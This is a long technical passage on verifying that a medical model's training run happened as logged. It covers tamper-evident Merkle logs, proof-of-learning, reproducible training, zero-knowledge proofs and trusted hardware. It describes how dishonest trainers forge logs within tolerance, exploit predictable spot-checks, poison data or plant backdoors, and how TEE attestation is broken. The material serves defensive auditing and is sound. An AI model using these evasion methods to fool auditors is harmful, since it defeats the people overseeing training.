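Here *e_i* is entry number *i* and *h_i* is its link. For example, a toy hash function could multiply the previous link by 7, add the new entry and keep the last two digits. The starting link is 0.

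| Entry | Original value | Original link | Link after someone changes entry 3 to 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 89 | 89 |
| 3 | 30 | 53 | 54 |
| 4 | 8 | 79 | 86 |
| 5 | 21 | 74 | 23 |

If an intruder changes only the entry, anyone who recalculates link 3 gets 54 instead of the stored 53. If the intruder corrects link 3 as well, link 4 no longer matches. To hide the edit, the intruder has to recalculate every link from the third onwards.

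Unfortunately, that is easy, because a computer can recalculate millions of links in seconds and the new chain will pass every internal check. The new chain ends in 23 instead of 74, but only someone who kept a copy of the 74 will notice. Signing the links stops an intruder who has no key, but the operator can sign the new links too. The chain is still useful because outsiders can protect the whole history by keeping only the latest link.

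### Proofs that don't need the whole log

Checking a hash chain takes a lot of data. An auditor who kept the link from entry one million and wants to check it against entry three million needs all two million entries in between. At 40 bytes each, that is 80 megabytes for one check.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log kept in a Merkle tree that grows as entries arrive. In a log of 80 million events, a proof that a random event was present took about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. The operator signs the tree's root each time it changes, and an auditor can then ask for two kinds of proof.

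An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, using the neighbouring hashes at each level, as with file 412. A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one, in the same order.

Suppose the log had three entries on Monday and seven on Friday, and the auditor kept both roots. Call the hashes of the entries *h₁* to *h₇*, and call the hash that covers entries 1 and 2 *h₁₂*. Monday's root is the hash of *h₁₂* and *h₃*. For Friday, the operator supplies four hashes: *h₁₂*, *h₃*, *h₄* and *h₅₆₇*. The auditor then makes these calculations:

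1. Hash *h₁₂* with *h₃* and compare the result with Monday's root.
2. Hash *h₃* with *h₄* to get *h₃₄*.
3. Hash *h₁₂* with *h₃₄* to get *h₁₂₃₄*.
4. Hash *h₁₂₃₄* with *h₅₆₇* and compare the result with Friday's root.

If the operator altered entry 2 during the week, *h₁₂* changed too. Monday's and Friday's roots can each be recomputed only from the value *h₁₂* had on that day, so no single set of four hashes can match both roots. The auditor can therefore detect the change without reading any of the entries.

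In Crosby and Wallach's design, a proof of either kind contains at most two hashes for each level of the tree. A log of three million entries has 22 levels, so a proof has at most 44 hashes, or about 1.4 kilobytes. Their prototype added 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing. The hospitals' training run uses three million notes in about four and a half hours, or 185 per second, so even the 2009 prototype could log each use separately.

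Certificate Transparency works the same way on a much larger scale. Its public logs let website owners discover certificates issued for their domains without permission. The hospitals could also use existing software, such as Trillian. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, describes how Trillian stores records in a Merkle tree.

### Why outsiders have to keep the roots

A dishonest operator can still keep two logs, showing one to the hospitals and the other to the regulator. The logs might match up to entry 500, where the hospitals' copy records an approved dataset and the regulator's copy records a different one. The signatures and proofs in each log are valid, so the hospitals and the regulator can discover the deception only by comparing roots.

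Crosby and Wallach treat the operator as untrusted and rely on auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. Anyone who adds an entry receives a signed root and immediately passes it on to the auditors, who compare the roots and demand consistency proofs between them. An honest auditor must check each root, but not every auditor has to check every root.

Auditors can save work by checking roots at random, but this mainly catches operators who cheat often. If they check a tenth of the roots, an operator who issues one false root has a 90% chance of escaping. With 50 false roots, the chance falls to about 0.5%. An operator might need only one false entry in a training run, so the hospitals should check every root, which takes little work with proofs this small.

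A more organised version uses witnesses, outside parties that sign a root only after checking that it is consistent with the last one they signed. A witness stores only the latest root and the number of entries. The ten hospitals could act as witnesses for one another and accept a root only if at least seven have signed it. To get two conflicting roots accepted, the operator would need 14 signatures from ten hospitals, so at least four would have to sign both. Roots could still be accepted with three hospitals offline.

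Publishing the root in a newspaper or on a public blockchain has a similar effect, because everyone sees the same value. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers copy and extend, which makes old entries very hard to change. Ten hospitals that know one another gain little from it, but it could help if patients or the public also want to check the log. Everyone checking the log would have to agree beforehand where to look, because otherwise the operator could publish two different roots in different places.

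With any of these methods, an entry is protected only after a root covering it has left the operator's control. If roots go out hourly, an intruder has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries. The hospitals could use hourly roots for routine work and ask for signatures immediately after a key release or a change to the approved dataset.

### Recording every use of every note

The hospitals may want to know exactly when the model trained on a particular note, for example if the note later turns out to be poisoned. A compact record could hold a 32-byte identifier for the note, 4 bytes for the training step and 4 for its position in the batch. For a million notes and three passes, the total is

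1,000,000 × 3 × 40 bytes = 120,000,000 bytes, or 120 megabytes.

Storing every hash in the tree would add about 190 megabytes, although the software can recalculate them when needed. Even with these hashes, the total is much smaller than a single 2-gigabyte checkpoint. A large developer training on 15 trillion tokens would need more space. At 500 tokens per document, one pass uses 30 billion documents, which would take 1.2 terabytes to record.

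The log can take far less space if the program shuffles the notes with a recorded random seed, because an auditor can then recreate the order from a few bytes. But the seed shows only the order the program should have used, so it would not reveal that an intruder had swapped a batch in memory. An intermediate option is to log one hash for each batch as the program reads it. With 100 notes per batch, that makes 30,000 records, or 1.2 megabytes.

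### FG-Trac's design and overhead

Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, built a system called FG-Trac that records individual examples in this way. It keeps five logs:

- the link between each person and a hashed identifier
- whether each example was for training, validation or testing
- how much attention the model paid to each type of data, such as brain scans or patient details
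- estimates of how each training example affected particular predictions
- times, model versions, computing costs and main events of the run

FG-Trac encrypts the entries, combines them in a Merkle tree and periodically writes the root to a blockchain. Someone with permission can look up a person's identifier and receive the matching entries with inclusion proofs. For one participant in a study of attention disorders, the system showed the participant's role in the dataset and the last training pass that used their data.

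The estimates of influence use an existing method called TracInCP. At each of several checkpoints *c*, the software calculates the gradient *g_c* for two examples, multiplies the gradients weight by weight and adds up the products:

influence of *a* on *b* = Σ *g_c*(*a*) · *g_c*(*b*)

Training on *a* tends to improve the prediction for *b* if the total is positive and worsen it if the total is negative. When Chen and colleagues looked up a picture of a deer, pictures of other deer had the highest scores, from 8.85 to 12.14. Pictures of frogs, cats and horses scored about −1.6.

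The overhead varied widely between a standard set of small pictures and two sets of brain scans:

| Dataset | Time per pass without FG-Trac | Time per pass with FG-Trac | Increase | Size of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60,000 pictures | 9.31 s | 9.47 s | 1.7% | 1,199 MB |
| ABIDE, 871 people | 0.53 s | 1.31 s | 2.5 times as long | 1,072 MB |
| ADHD-200, 582 people | 0.28 s | 0.83 s | 2.9 times as long | 479 MB |

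Accuracy hardly changed in any of the tests. The multiples for brain scans are large, but each pass took only about half a second longer on one dataset and three-quarters of a second longer on the other. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra time to logging every batch and storing gradients for the influence scores.

The size of the log could be a bigger problem. The log seems to grow with the square of the number of people, although the paper describes growth as linear in the number of people and events. ABIDE has 1.50 times as many people as ADHD-200, and its log is 2.24 times as large, which is about 1.50 squared. This would happen if the system stored a record of about 1.4 kilobytes for every pair of people. Two datasets are too few to establish this pattern, but if it continued, a million notes would need about 1.4 petabytes.

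Influence scores would also take the hospitals a lot of computation. Calculating a gradient for every note at one checkpoint takes about as much work as one pass of training. The whole run has three passes, so scoring ten checkpoints would take more than three times as long as training. The hospitals should log every use of a note and save the checkpoints, then calculate influence scores only if they need to investigate a particular prediction.

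Chen and colleagues recalculated the roots from the stored logs, and they matched the roots on the blockchain every time. This confirms that nobody altered the logs after the system committed the roots, but it doesn't test whether the logs were complete. The paper says that FG-Trac does not deal with operators who deliberately bypass or suppress logging before that point.

### What a sound log can miss

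If an insider flips 312 correct labels and records "312 labels corrected", the log will preserve the false entry and every proof will still succeed. The next section covers ways to test whether the entries about training are true.

Events that nobody logs are harder to find because they leave nothing to check. To reduce this problem, the hospitals' key server could refuse to release a data key until seven hospitals have signed a root that includes the request. Anyone reading the notes through that server would then have to leave an entry first. The training program should also write a numbered entry every minute, so that a gap shows that it stopped or that someone blocked its messages. Comparing the log with records kept elsewhere can reveal further gaps. For example, if the storage company bills for 1,150 file reads but the log contains only 1,000, someone should find out who made the other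 150.

Stolen signing keys do less damage when witnesses hold the log's roots. A thief with the log operator's key can sign new roots, but if the thief has altered past entries, those roots won't be consistent with the ones the witnesses hold. A thief with a data engineer's key can add false entries in the engineer's name. When the hospitals discover the theft, they should log the time from which they no longer trust the key. Roots signed before that time still show which entries already existed, so the thief can't backdate new ones.

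Where no witness is available, the logging software can protect older entries by changing its secret key regularly. Each hour it could use the key to compute check values for the new entries, replace the key with its hash and delete the old one. An intruder who takes over at noon gets the noon key and can forge everything from then on, but can't work backwards to the 11 a.m. key because nobody can reverse the hash. Crosby and Wallach consider this protection, called forward integrity, too weak against an operator who may be dishonest from the start.

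Someone also has to look at the results. If software marks 0.1% of three million entries as suspicious, staff will receive 3,000 alerts and probably stop reading them. It is better to send alerts only for a few serious events, such as a failed consistency proof or a key request at an unexpected time, and to stop the run automatically when one occurs. The hospitals could also occasionally stage a fake key request to see whether anyone responds.

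Crosby and Wallach's design can help auditors focus on the important entries. The person or program that adds an entry can mark it as important. Each node in the tree then records whether any entry beneath it has that mark, and the node's hash covers this record. An auditor who asks for all the important entries receives them with a proof that the list is complete, and can skip whole branches that contain none. If the run had 40 key releases and overrides among three million entries, the auditor could read those 40 and know that the operator had not left one out. But this works only if whoever adds an entry marks it honestly.

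### Personal data in a permanent record

An audit log can reveal a lot about patients even if it contains no clinical text. For example, an entry showing that patient 4,071 was in a sepsis dataset may disclose a diagnosis. Access records also show what employees did and when.

Replacing the patient's number with an ordinary hash, as FG-Trac does using SHA-256 without a secret key, gives weak protection. If a health service uses ten-digit patient numbers, there are only 10 billion possibilities. A computer that calculates a billion hashes per second can try them all in ten seconds and match each hash to a number.

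A keyed hash prevents this because nobody can test a guess without the secret key. The hospitals could give each patient a random 32-byte key and identify the patient in each log entry by

*p* = *H*( patient's key, entry number )

Using the entry number gives the same patient a different identifier in each entry, so someone who steals the log can't follow one patient through it. An authorised auditor with the patient's key can recalculate the identifiers and find that patient's entries. Keys for a million patients would take up 32 megabytes. Each hospital should store its own patients' keys away from the log.

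This arrangement also helps the hospital meet its deletion duties while keeping a permanent log. As with the stored notes, the hospital can erase the patient's key, and the identifiers in the log become random-looking values that nobody can connect to the patient. Entries that need more detail can hold text encrypted with the same kind of key. The tree should hash the encrypted text so that every proof still works after the hospital erases the key.

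The hospital also has to erase the key's backups. Even then, the remaining details could still identify someone. For instance, an entry might record that a particular hospital removed its only note about a very rare disease. The hospitals should agree in advance with their data-protection authority on whether erasing keys counts as deletion.

The operator can also delete an entry's entire contents and keep only its hash, which is all the tree needs for the other proofs to work. With Crosby and Wallach's marks, the operator can prove that no important entry was deleted. If an entry's contents are easy to guess, the operator should add a secret random value to the entry before hashing it, and later delete that value along with the contents.

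A dishonest insider who poisoned 1,000 notes could destroy the evidence by submitting deletion requests for the patients in those notes before anyone investigates. Each deletion request should therefore require two approvals and have its own log entry, showing how many keys the hospital erased and why, without naming the patients.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical products. Several of its provisions concern training records and tampering, but none requires a log like the one described here.

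*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation. These purposes mostly concern a system in use, so the article probably doesn't require a log of the original training run.

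Draft technical standards support that narrow reading. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German engineering association VDE, describes one draft under which systems log events during operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. *Record-keeping*, a guide by the German research institute aai-institute, reads Article 12 more broadly and connects it to identifying the training data and reconstructing how the developer produced the model. The broad reading is more plausible when a developer retrains a product already on the market, because retraining could be a substantial modification.

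The Act's rules on data and documentation cover training records more directly. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to manage their training, validation and testing data properly, including where the data came from and how they labelled, cleaned and updated it. The datasets must also be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to include the origin of the datasets, the cleaning methods and the cybersecurity measures. It also requires test logs and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed.

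A developer could meet these requirements with written descriptions. Neither text requires hashes, a record of each example or protection against the developer rewriting its own files. A tamper-evident log would still help show that the descriptions are accurate. *Article 18* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The hospitals should therefore keep dataset roots, software versions and approvals separate from patient-level entries, which they may have to delete sooner.

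The European Commission's *Article 15* requires security measures that include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve poisoning attacks on training data or pre-trained components. It leaves the choice of method to the developer.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

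| Type of high-risk system | Date the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A sepsis model sold as a medical device would probably fall under the later date. If a system is already on the market by then, the rules apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could matter for public hospitals. The regulation also lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where the safety law covering a product already gives equivalent protection.

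The technical standards for Article 12 were also unfinished in mid-2026. In May, the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC published a draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with clauses on log storage, protection, retention and privacy. In June, Smith (2026) noted in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither this draft nor the international standard it builds on was final. VDE's account of the international draft suggests that companies won't have to keep every log indefinitely, only those they need for regulatory or legal reasons.

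## Checking that the logged training run took place

A log can pass every consistency proof and still describe a training run that never happened. Suppose the ten hospitals hire a company to train their model. The company could skip two of the three passes, add notes of its own or deliver a model it already had, and then log the run it had promised. The hospitals have to test the log against the model to catch this.

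Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed checking a logged run by re-execution, which means repeating part of the run to see whether it gives the recorded result. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals as checkpoints, along with the settings, hashes of the training examples and the order in which the program used them. A verifier loads one of these checkpoints, trains on the recorded examples up to the next checkpoint, and compares the new weights with the saved ones. Each stretch starts from saved weights, so the verifier can check any stretch without repeating the earlier ones.

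The initial weights need a separate check, because a dishonest trainer could start from a finished model and claim its weights were random. Jia and colleagues test statistically whether the initial weights look like random draws. In their experiments, one to seven training steps were typically enough to make the weights fail the test. The hospitals start from a public model, so they only have to compare its hash with the published one.

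### Why an honest rerun differs

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums into many pieces, and the order in which it combines them can depend on the chip, the software and the number of GPUs. The differences start tiny, but they grow because each training step builds on the last.

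Jia and colleagues measured this growth on a small image classifier. They scaled the error so that 1 was the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step gave an error of 0.001, but repeating all 200 passes without a break gave 0.955, so the rerun was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. Software settings meant to remove randomness reduced the error only to 0.569, and they slowed training and lowered accuracy.

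The verifier therefore restarts from each saved checkpoint and accepts any result within a set tolerance. The tolerance has to be larger than the largest error in an honest rerun and much smaller than the distance between unrelated models. Saving one checkpoint per pass kept the errors low enough in these tests, and many developers already do this.

### False logs that fit within the tolerance

A tolerance can let a forged training log pass verification. Suppose a model has one weight, which is 0 at the start and 10 at the end, and the tolerance is 0.1. A forger who has only the finished model can invent 199 checkpoints in between, each 0.05 above the last, and list training examples that hardly move the weight. When the verifier repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, the weight ends about 0.05 from the logged value, which is within the tolerance.

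Fang, Jia and colleagues found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that verifiers could defeat an early forgery of this type by requiring checkpoints closer together. But the team, which included several of the method's inventors, then built forgeries that worked across different settings and took far less computation than earlier ones. They concluded that nobody can set a provably safe tolerance without a better theory of how rounding errors and other noise affect training.

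They also found a weakness in how the original method chooses what to repeat. To save time, the verifier repeats only the stretches of training with the largest weight changes in each pass, because a forged log is likely to contain sudden jumps. A forger who knows this can include a few large changes from real training, which the verifier will check, and invent the rest of the log. Verifiers should instead choose stretches at random, after the trainer has committed to the log.

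A forger can also lie about which data the model was trained on. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes replacing the examples in a log with others that produce almost the same weight changes. A company that had trained on stolen notes could use such a log to claim that it had trained only on the hospitals' notes.

### Testing what the model remembers

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes deriving the random seed from the data to make a training record harder to forge. The trainer hashes every example, joins the hashes to a short number it chooses, and hashes the result to get the seed. The seed sets the order of the examples and, for a model trained from scratch, the starting weights. Changing one letter of one note reshuffles the entire dataset, so a forger can't design a note to push the weights in a chosen direction,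 because they don't know what the weights will be when the model reaches it.

Their second tool uses the fact that a model does slightly better on examples it has just seen. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the memorisation score is

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on *d*

Suppose held-out notes have an average loss of 2.50, and the loss on the notes in one stretch falls from 2.49 before the stretch to 2.38 after it. The score of the notes in the stretch rises from 0.01 to 0.12, which suggests that the model trained on them at that point. If the score doesn't rise, the verifier should repeat the stretch. Testing 1% of the examples this way adds about 1.3% to the computing needed for the original run.

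In experiments with GPT-2, the test exposed invented checkpoints and logs that joined two separate runs. It can't find secretly added data, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more text or 5% computer code to one stretch of training, however, the weights moved noticeably further than usual, and repeating the stretch confirmed the difference. They say their method can't yet detect small additions or inserted backdoors.

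The method assumes that the verifier can see the data, code and weights and will keep them secret. The hospitals would have to give an auditor access to a million clinical notes, preferably on a machine that stays on their premises. The method also assumes that the trainer has all the data before training starts, which rules out reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data.

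### How many steps to repeat

If a share *p* of the steps is false and the verifier repeats *k* random steps of a long run, the chance of including at least one false step is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

| Share of steps altered | Chance that 300 random steps include one | Steps needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 29,956 |

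Sampling is good at catching a company that skipped much of the work, but a backdoor may need very few steps. With 100 notes per batch, the hospitals' run has 30,000 steps. The roughly 1,000 poisoned examples that Pallakonda and colleagues needed would fit into ten steps, and a verifier who repeated 300 random steps would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one of those ten. If only three steps were altered, the verifier would have to repeat about 19,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

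To repeat a single step, the verifier also needs the weights from just before it. Saving 2 gigabytes at every step would take 60 terabytes. If the company instead saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the verifier has only 30 stretches to choose from, and repeating ten of them gives a one in three chance of including any particular one.

The hospitals' whole run takes only about four and a half hours on one GPU, so they should repeat all 30 stretches, each from its saved checkpoint. Sampling makes more sense for developers whose runs take weeks on thousands of GPUs. But even a full rerun can miss a small change if its effect on the weights is within the tolerance.

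### Making every rerun match exactly

If honest reruns matched bit for bit, the verifier could compare the hash of the result with the one in the log, without needing a tolerance. Any difference would show that the log or the rerun's setup was wrong. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieved exact matches across three types of NVIDIA GPU, for models with up to 117 million parameters. Their method calculates at higher precision, rounds the results and shares some of the rounding decisions with the verifier.

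*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger example, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters that the company Gensyn trained on 400 billion tokens. The software performs every sum in a fixed order and calculates each random number from the seed and its position. It also keeps the documents in the same order regardless of how many GPUs are used. Anyone can repeat a step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and compare the hashes.

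This made training about five times slower than with standard software on the same 48 GPUs. Hashing the model took another 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step. To save time, Gensyn did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and the model's loss ended up about 0.2 higher than in a comparison run at 16 bits. The library that makes the results match is proprietary, so auditors also have to rely on Gensyn's software.

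At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat one typical step and nearly two and a half years to repeat all 80,957. They propose having many independent auditors check different steps. Someone would have to assign the steps, because if 80,957 auditors each picked one at random, about 37% of the steps would go unchecked. Gensyn released checkpoints only every 100 steps, so an auditor probably has to repeat up to 99 earlier steps to reach the one they want to check.

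*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster way to make results match. The order of addition affects the result only when the computer has to round. With three digits, 100 + 4 + 4 is 108 in any order, because every intermediate result fits. The software uses 4-bit numbers, which are so coarse that 99.2% of the matrix results examined could be added exactly in the GPU's normal format. It checks which results can safely be added this way and uses a slower exact method for the rest. On models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, it increased the time per step by 12% to 61% for larger inputs and by up to 77% for smaller ones. An 8-billion-parameter model gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips, though the test lasted only 200 steps.

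Requiring the verifier to use the same hardware lowers the overhead further. Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of 2% for a repeatable mode in Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training library, as long as the GPUs and the division of work between them stay the same. Large developers can also work this way. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), DeepSeek made training of its V4 model repeatable from end to end. The hospitals need only one GPU, so they should ask the company for repeatable settings and rerun the job on the same type of GPU with the same software versions.

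### SciCheck's two checks

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combines re-execution with a statistical test. Before training, a scientist posts a blueprint of the dataset, model design, settings and procedure to a tamper-evident ledger. After a rejection, the scientist can post another blueprint, but the ledger keeps every attempt.

After each pass, the scientist commits its checkpoints to the ledger as a Merkle root. Random numbers generated only after this commitment determine which stretches of training the verifier will check. The scientist keeps the checkpoints for those stretches and deletes the rest, which cuts storage by a factor of 5 to 17. In the tests, the verifier repeated ten stretches of 50 steps each. The verifier set the tolerance at ten times the largest error found when repeating parts of their own training run.

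The statistical test uses a judge model, a small neural network that checks measurements from each step, such as the size of the gradient, for unusual patterns. The verifier trains it on measurements from their own run. A separate rule checks how consistently the gradient points in one direction and rejects anything below 40% of the verifier's own level. If a cheat reverses the sign of a share *s* of the gradient's values, this consistency falls to (1 − 2*s*)² of its normal level, which is 64% when *s* is 10% and 16% when *s* is 30%.

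Nguyen and colleagues tested three types of cheating on three kinds of small model. SciCheck rejected every run with reversed gradients or poisoned labels. It also rejected 4.4% of honest runs for one kind of model and none for the other two. Fabricated runs, in which the scientist stopped training early and invented the remaining record, were harder to catch:

| Share of the run fabricated | Expected to pass the spot-check, at most | Passed both checks |
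|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31% to 47% |
| 30% | 3% | 2% to 4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

Re-execution accounted for nearly all of the detection. The judge was only slightly better than chance at telling fabricated runs from honest ones, because the forger had copied real measurements and added a little noise. Checking 29 stretches instead of ten would catch 95% of runs that were 10% fabricated. A scientist who tampered with only one stretch, for example to plant a backdoor, would have been caught between 1.5% and 12% of the time.

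SciCheck took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as training the model again, mainly because the verifier has to train a reference model. The largest model had about 500,000 parameters, and the researchers did not build the ledger or test forgers who design logs to survive re-execution. They point out that once all ten choices have appeared, the scientist knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. They also note that the design does not force the stretches to join up, so a scientist could train one model honestly and submit another. Anyone adapting the method should check that each stretch starts with the weights that ended the previous one, and that the last stretch ends with the submitted model.

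### Proving every step without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof of training could cover every step without giving the verifier the notes. It relies on checking a calculation, which can be much easier than doing it. Suppose a company claims that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. Repeating the calculation the usual way takes a billion small multiplications. But the verifier can pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, *r*, and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes three million. If *C* is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ.

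A proof system turns a whole training step into equations and applies random checks like this one to numbers that stay hidden. The trainer can also prove that every example came from the dataset with the signed Merkle root. The software can combine the proofs for thousands of steps into one short proof.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports doing this for LoRA adapters. The rank in the table is the width of the adapters' matrices.

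| Measure | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove one step | 16.8 seconds | 31.2 seconds |
| Memory needed | 23.6 GB | 37.9 GB |
| Increase in perplexity | 2.2% | 2.9% |

The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop could check it in under 0.2 seconds. The increase in perplexity comes from replacing softmax and other functions with approximations that are easier to prove. At 16.8 seconds per step, proving the hospitals' 30,000 steps would take nearly six days.

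But the paper doesn't name the language model or give its size, so the hospitals can't tell whether their own model would take longer. The times also look surprisingly short. Each step trained on 64 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, which would require tens of trillions of operations even for a model with 100 million parameters. Yet the paper reports only a few million constraints per step, which are the equations that the proof has to satisfy. Shortcuts for matrix multiplication might explain the gap, but the paper gives too little detail to confirm this. The hospitals should ask for a demonstration on their own model before relying on these figures.

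If the times are accurate, this kind of proof would suit federated learning, because each hospital could prove its work to the other nine without showing them any notes. Attested hardware can serve the same purpose with much less computation, but the hospitals would have to trust the chip maker.

### Checking work by strangers

Projects that train models over the internet have to check work done on machines whose owners they don't know. Jia and colleagues suggested using proof-of-learning for this, where the project's organiser repeats some of each worker's steps. Akgül and colleagues simulated a similar arrangement with 200 participants. Checking 10% of the participants' steps in each round caught altered learning rates and forbidden data more than 99% of the time within two rounds.

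In Covenant-72B, validators score updates partly by how much they reduce the model's loss on samples of text. This takes less work than repeating the training and removes useless updates, but a backdoored update can also reduce the loss.

Most workers in INTELLECT-2 generated answers, and a worker could save money by using a smaller model. Prime Intellect's TOPLOC method, published in 2025, requires workers to send a compact record of the largest values inside the model during generation, about 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the values, allowing for small rounding differences. This is much faster than generating the answer because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one by one. TOPLOC can detect a different model or an altered prompt, but a worker could still generate many answers honestly and submit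 only the ones that push training in a chosen direction.

Gensyn's Verde, also from 2025, gives the same training job to two or more workers. If two disagree, a referee compares their hashes halfway through the run, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. In a run as long as OPEN-1B's, 17 comparisons are enough to find the first step where the workers disagree. The referee then narrows the dispute to a single operation and repeats only that. This catches even one altered step in 80,957, which random sampling would almost certainly miss. However, at least one worker has to be honest, the project pays for the training at least twice, and honest workers' results have to match bit for bit.

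### When the data was already poisoned

SciCheck caught the poisoned labels because the verifier repeated the steps on clean data. If the labels in the approved dataset had been wrong, the rerun would have matched. Donaghy and colleagues likewise say that auditing a run doesn't remove biases from the model. If an intruder poisons notes before the hospitals sign their dataset, every repeated step of an honest run will match the log, and a zero-knowledge proof of the run will be valid.

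## Combining the safeguards, and what the combination costs

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google combines encryption, attested hardware and a public log in a system that collects data from Android phones. Each phone encrypts its data and attaches a list of the computations that may use it, and Google's servers can decrypt the data only for those computations.

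Secure aggregation wasn't enough to protect what people typed on Google's Gboard keyboard. Google wanted to find new words for the keyboard's dictionary by adding up word lists from many phones. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) explains that even with secure aggregation, the server would see every word in the total, including a username or card number that only one person had typed. Users would have to trust Google to add noise and discard the rare words.

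### Following one upload

Suppose a phone has stored a slang word that the dictionary lacks.

1. The phone downloads an access policy, which lists the permitted computations, and an attestation report from the ledger. The ledger is a service inside a TEE that holds the decryption keys.
2. The phone checks that the report comes from genuine hardware and that a public log contains both the ledger's software and the policy.
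3. It encrypts the word with a new key, encrypts that key with the ledger's public key, and binds the policy to the result. If anyone swaps the policy, decryption fails.
4. It uploads everything and can then go offline.
5. Later, a program in another TEE asks the ledger for the key. The ledger checks the program's attestation against the policy, checks how often the data has already been used, and releases the key.
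6. The program limits each phone's contribution, counts the words, adds noise and releases only the words with high counts.

The ledger has to count uses because repeating a computation and averaging the results can remove most of the noise. If Google could repeat a count 100 times, each time with fresh noise that has a standard deviation of 10, the noise in the average would have a standard deviation of only 1. Google can't get around the limit by restarting the ledger, because the use counts and the keys are in the same memory, and losing the keys makes the data unreadable. Several TEEs hold copies of the ledger so that a single crash doesn't erase the counts and keys.

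### What an outside auditor can verify

An auditor can check the ledger software and policies without a phone or Google's help. An independent non-profit runs the public log, Rekor, which is part of the Sigstore project. Phones reject any ledger software or policy that isn't in the log, so the auditor can see every version a phone might accept. The auditor can then build the published source code and compare the resulting hash with the logged one.

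This assumes that the log's operator is honest and that somebody reads the code. Phones could also require a signature from an independent reviewer, but Eichner and colleagues say the production system didn't yet require one.

Auditors can't verify that Google deletes the data on time. The ledger's keys expire, but a TEE has no trustworthy clock, so Google's servers supply the time. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) explains that phones won't upload if the clock is badly wrong, because the keys will look expired or not yet valid. After the upload, though, Google could hold the clock back and keep the data readable for longer.

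### Attacks the design leaves out

Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks, side channels and processor flaws from their threat model. Their argument that physical attacks require a very high degree of sophistication looks less reassuring since the 2025 attacks, which needed less than $1,000 of equipment. TEE.fail worked against both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, which Google's system uses. According to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), the attack exposed encrypted data on AMD processors while programs were running. On Intel machines, it extracted attestation keys, which an attacker could use to impersonate an approved program and request decryption keys from the ledger.

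This is a problem because the design is meant to restrain the operator, who may also control the building. Eichner and colleagues claim only that privacy holds if either the hardware works as promised or nobody running the rest of the system attacks it. That guarantee still helps against a curious analyst or a remote hacker, but it doesn't protect users from Google if Google tampers with its own servers.

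Some attacks on attestation don't need physical access. AMD's processors derive a different attestation key for each firmware version, so that a machine with old firmware can't pass as updated. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the secret behind these keys from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. An attacker with that secret could make an outdated machine look current and get it past a rule against old firmware.

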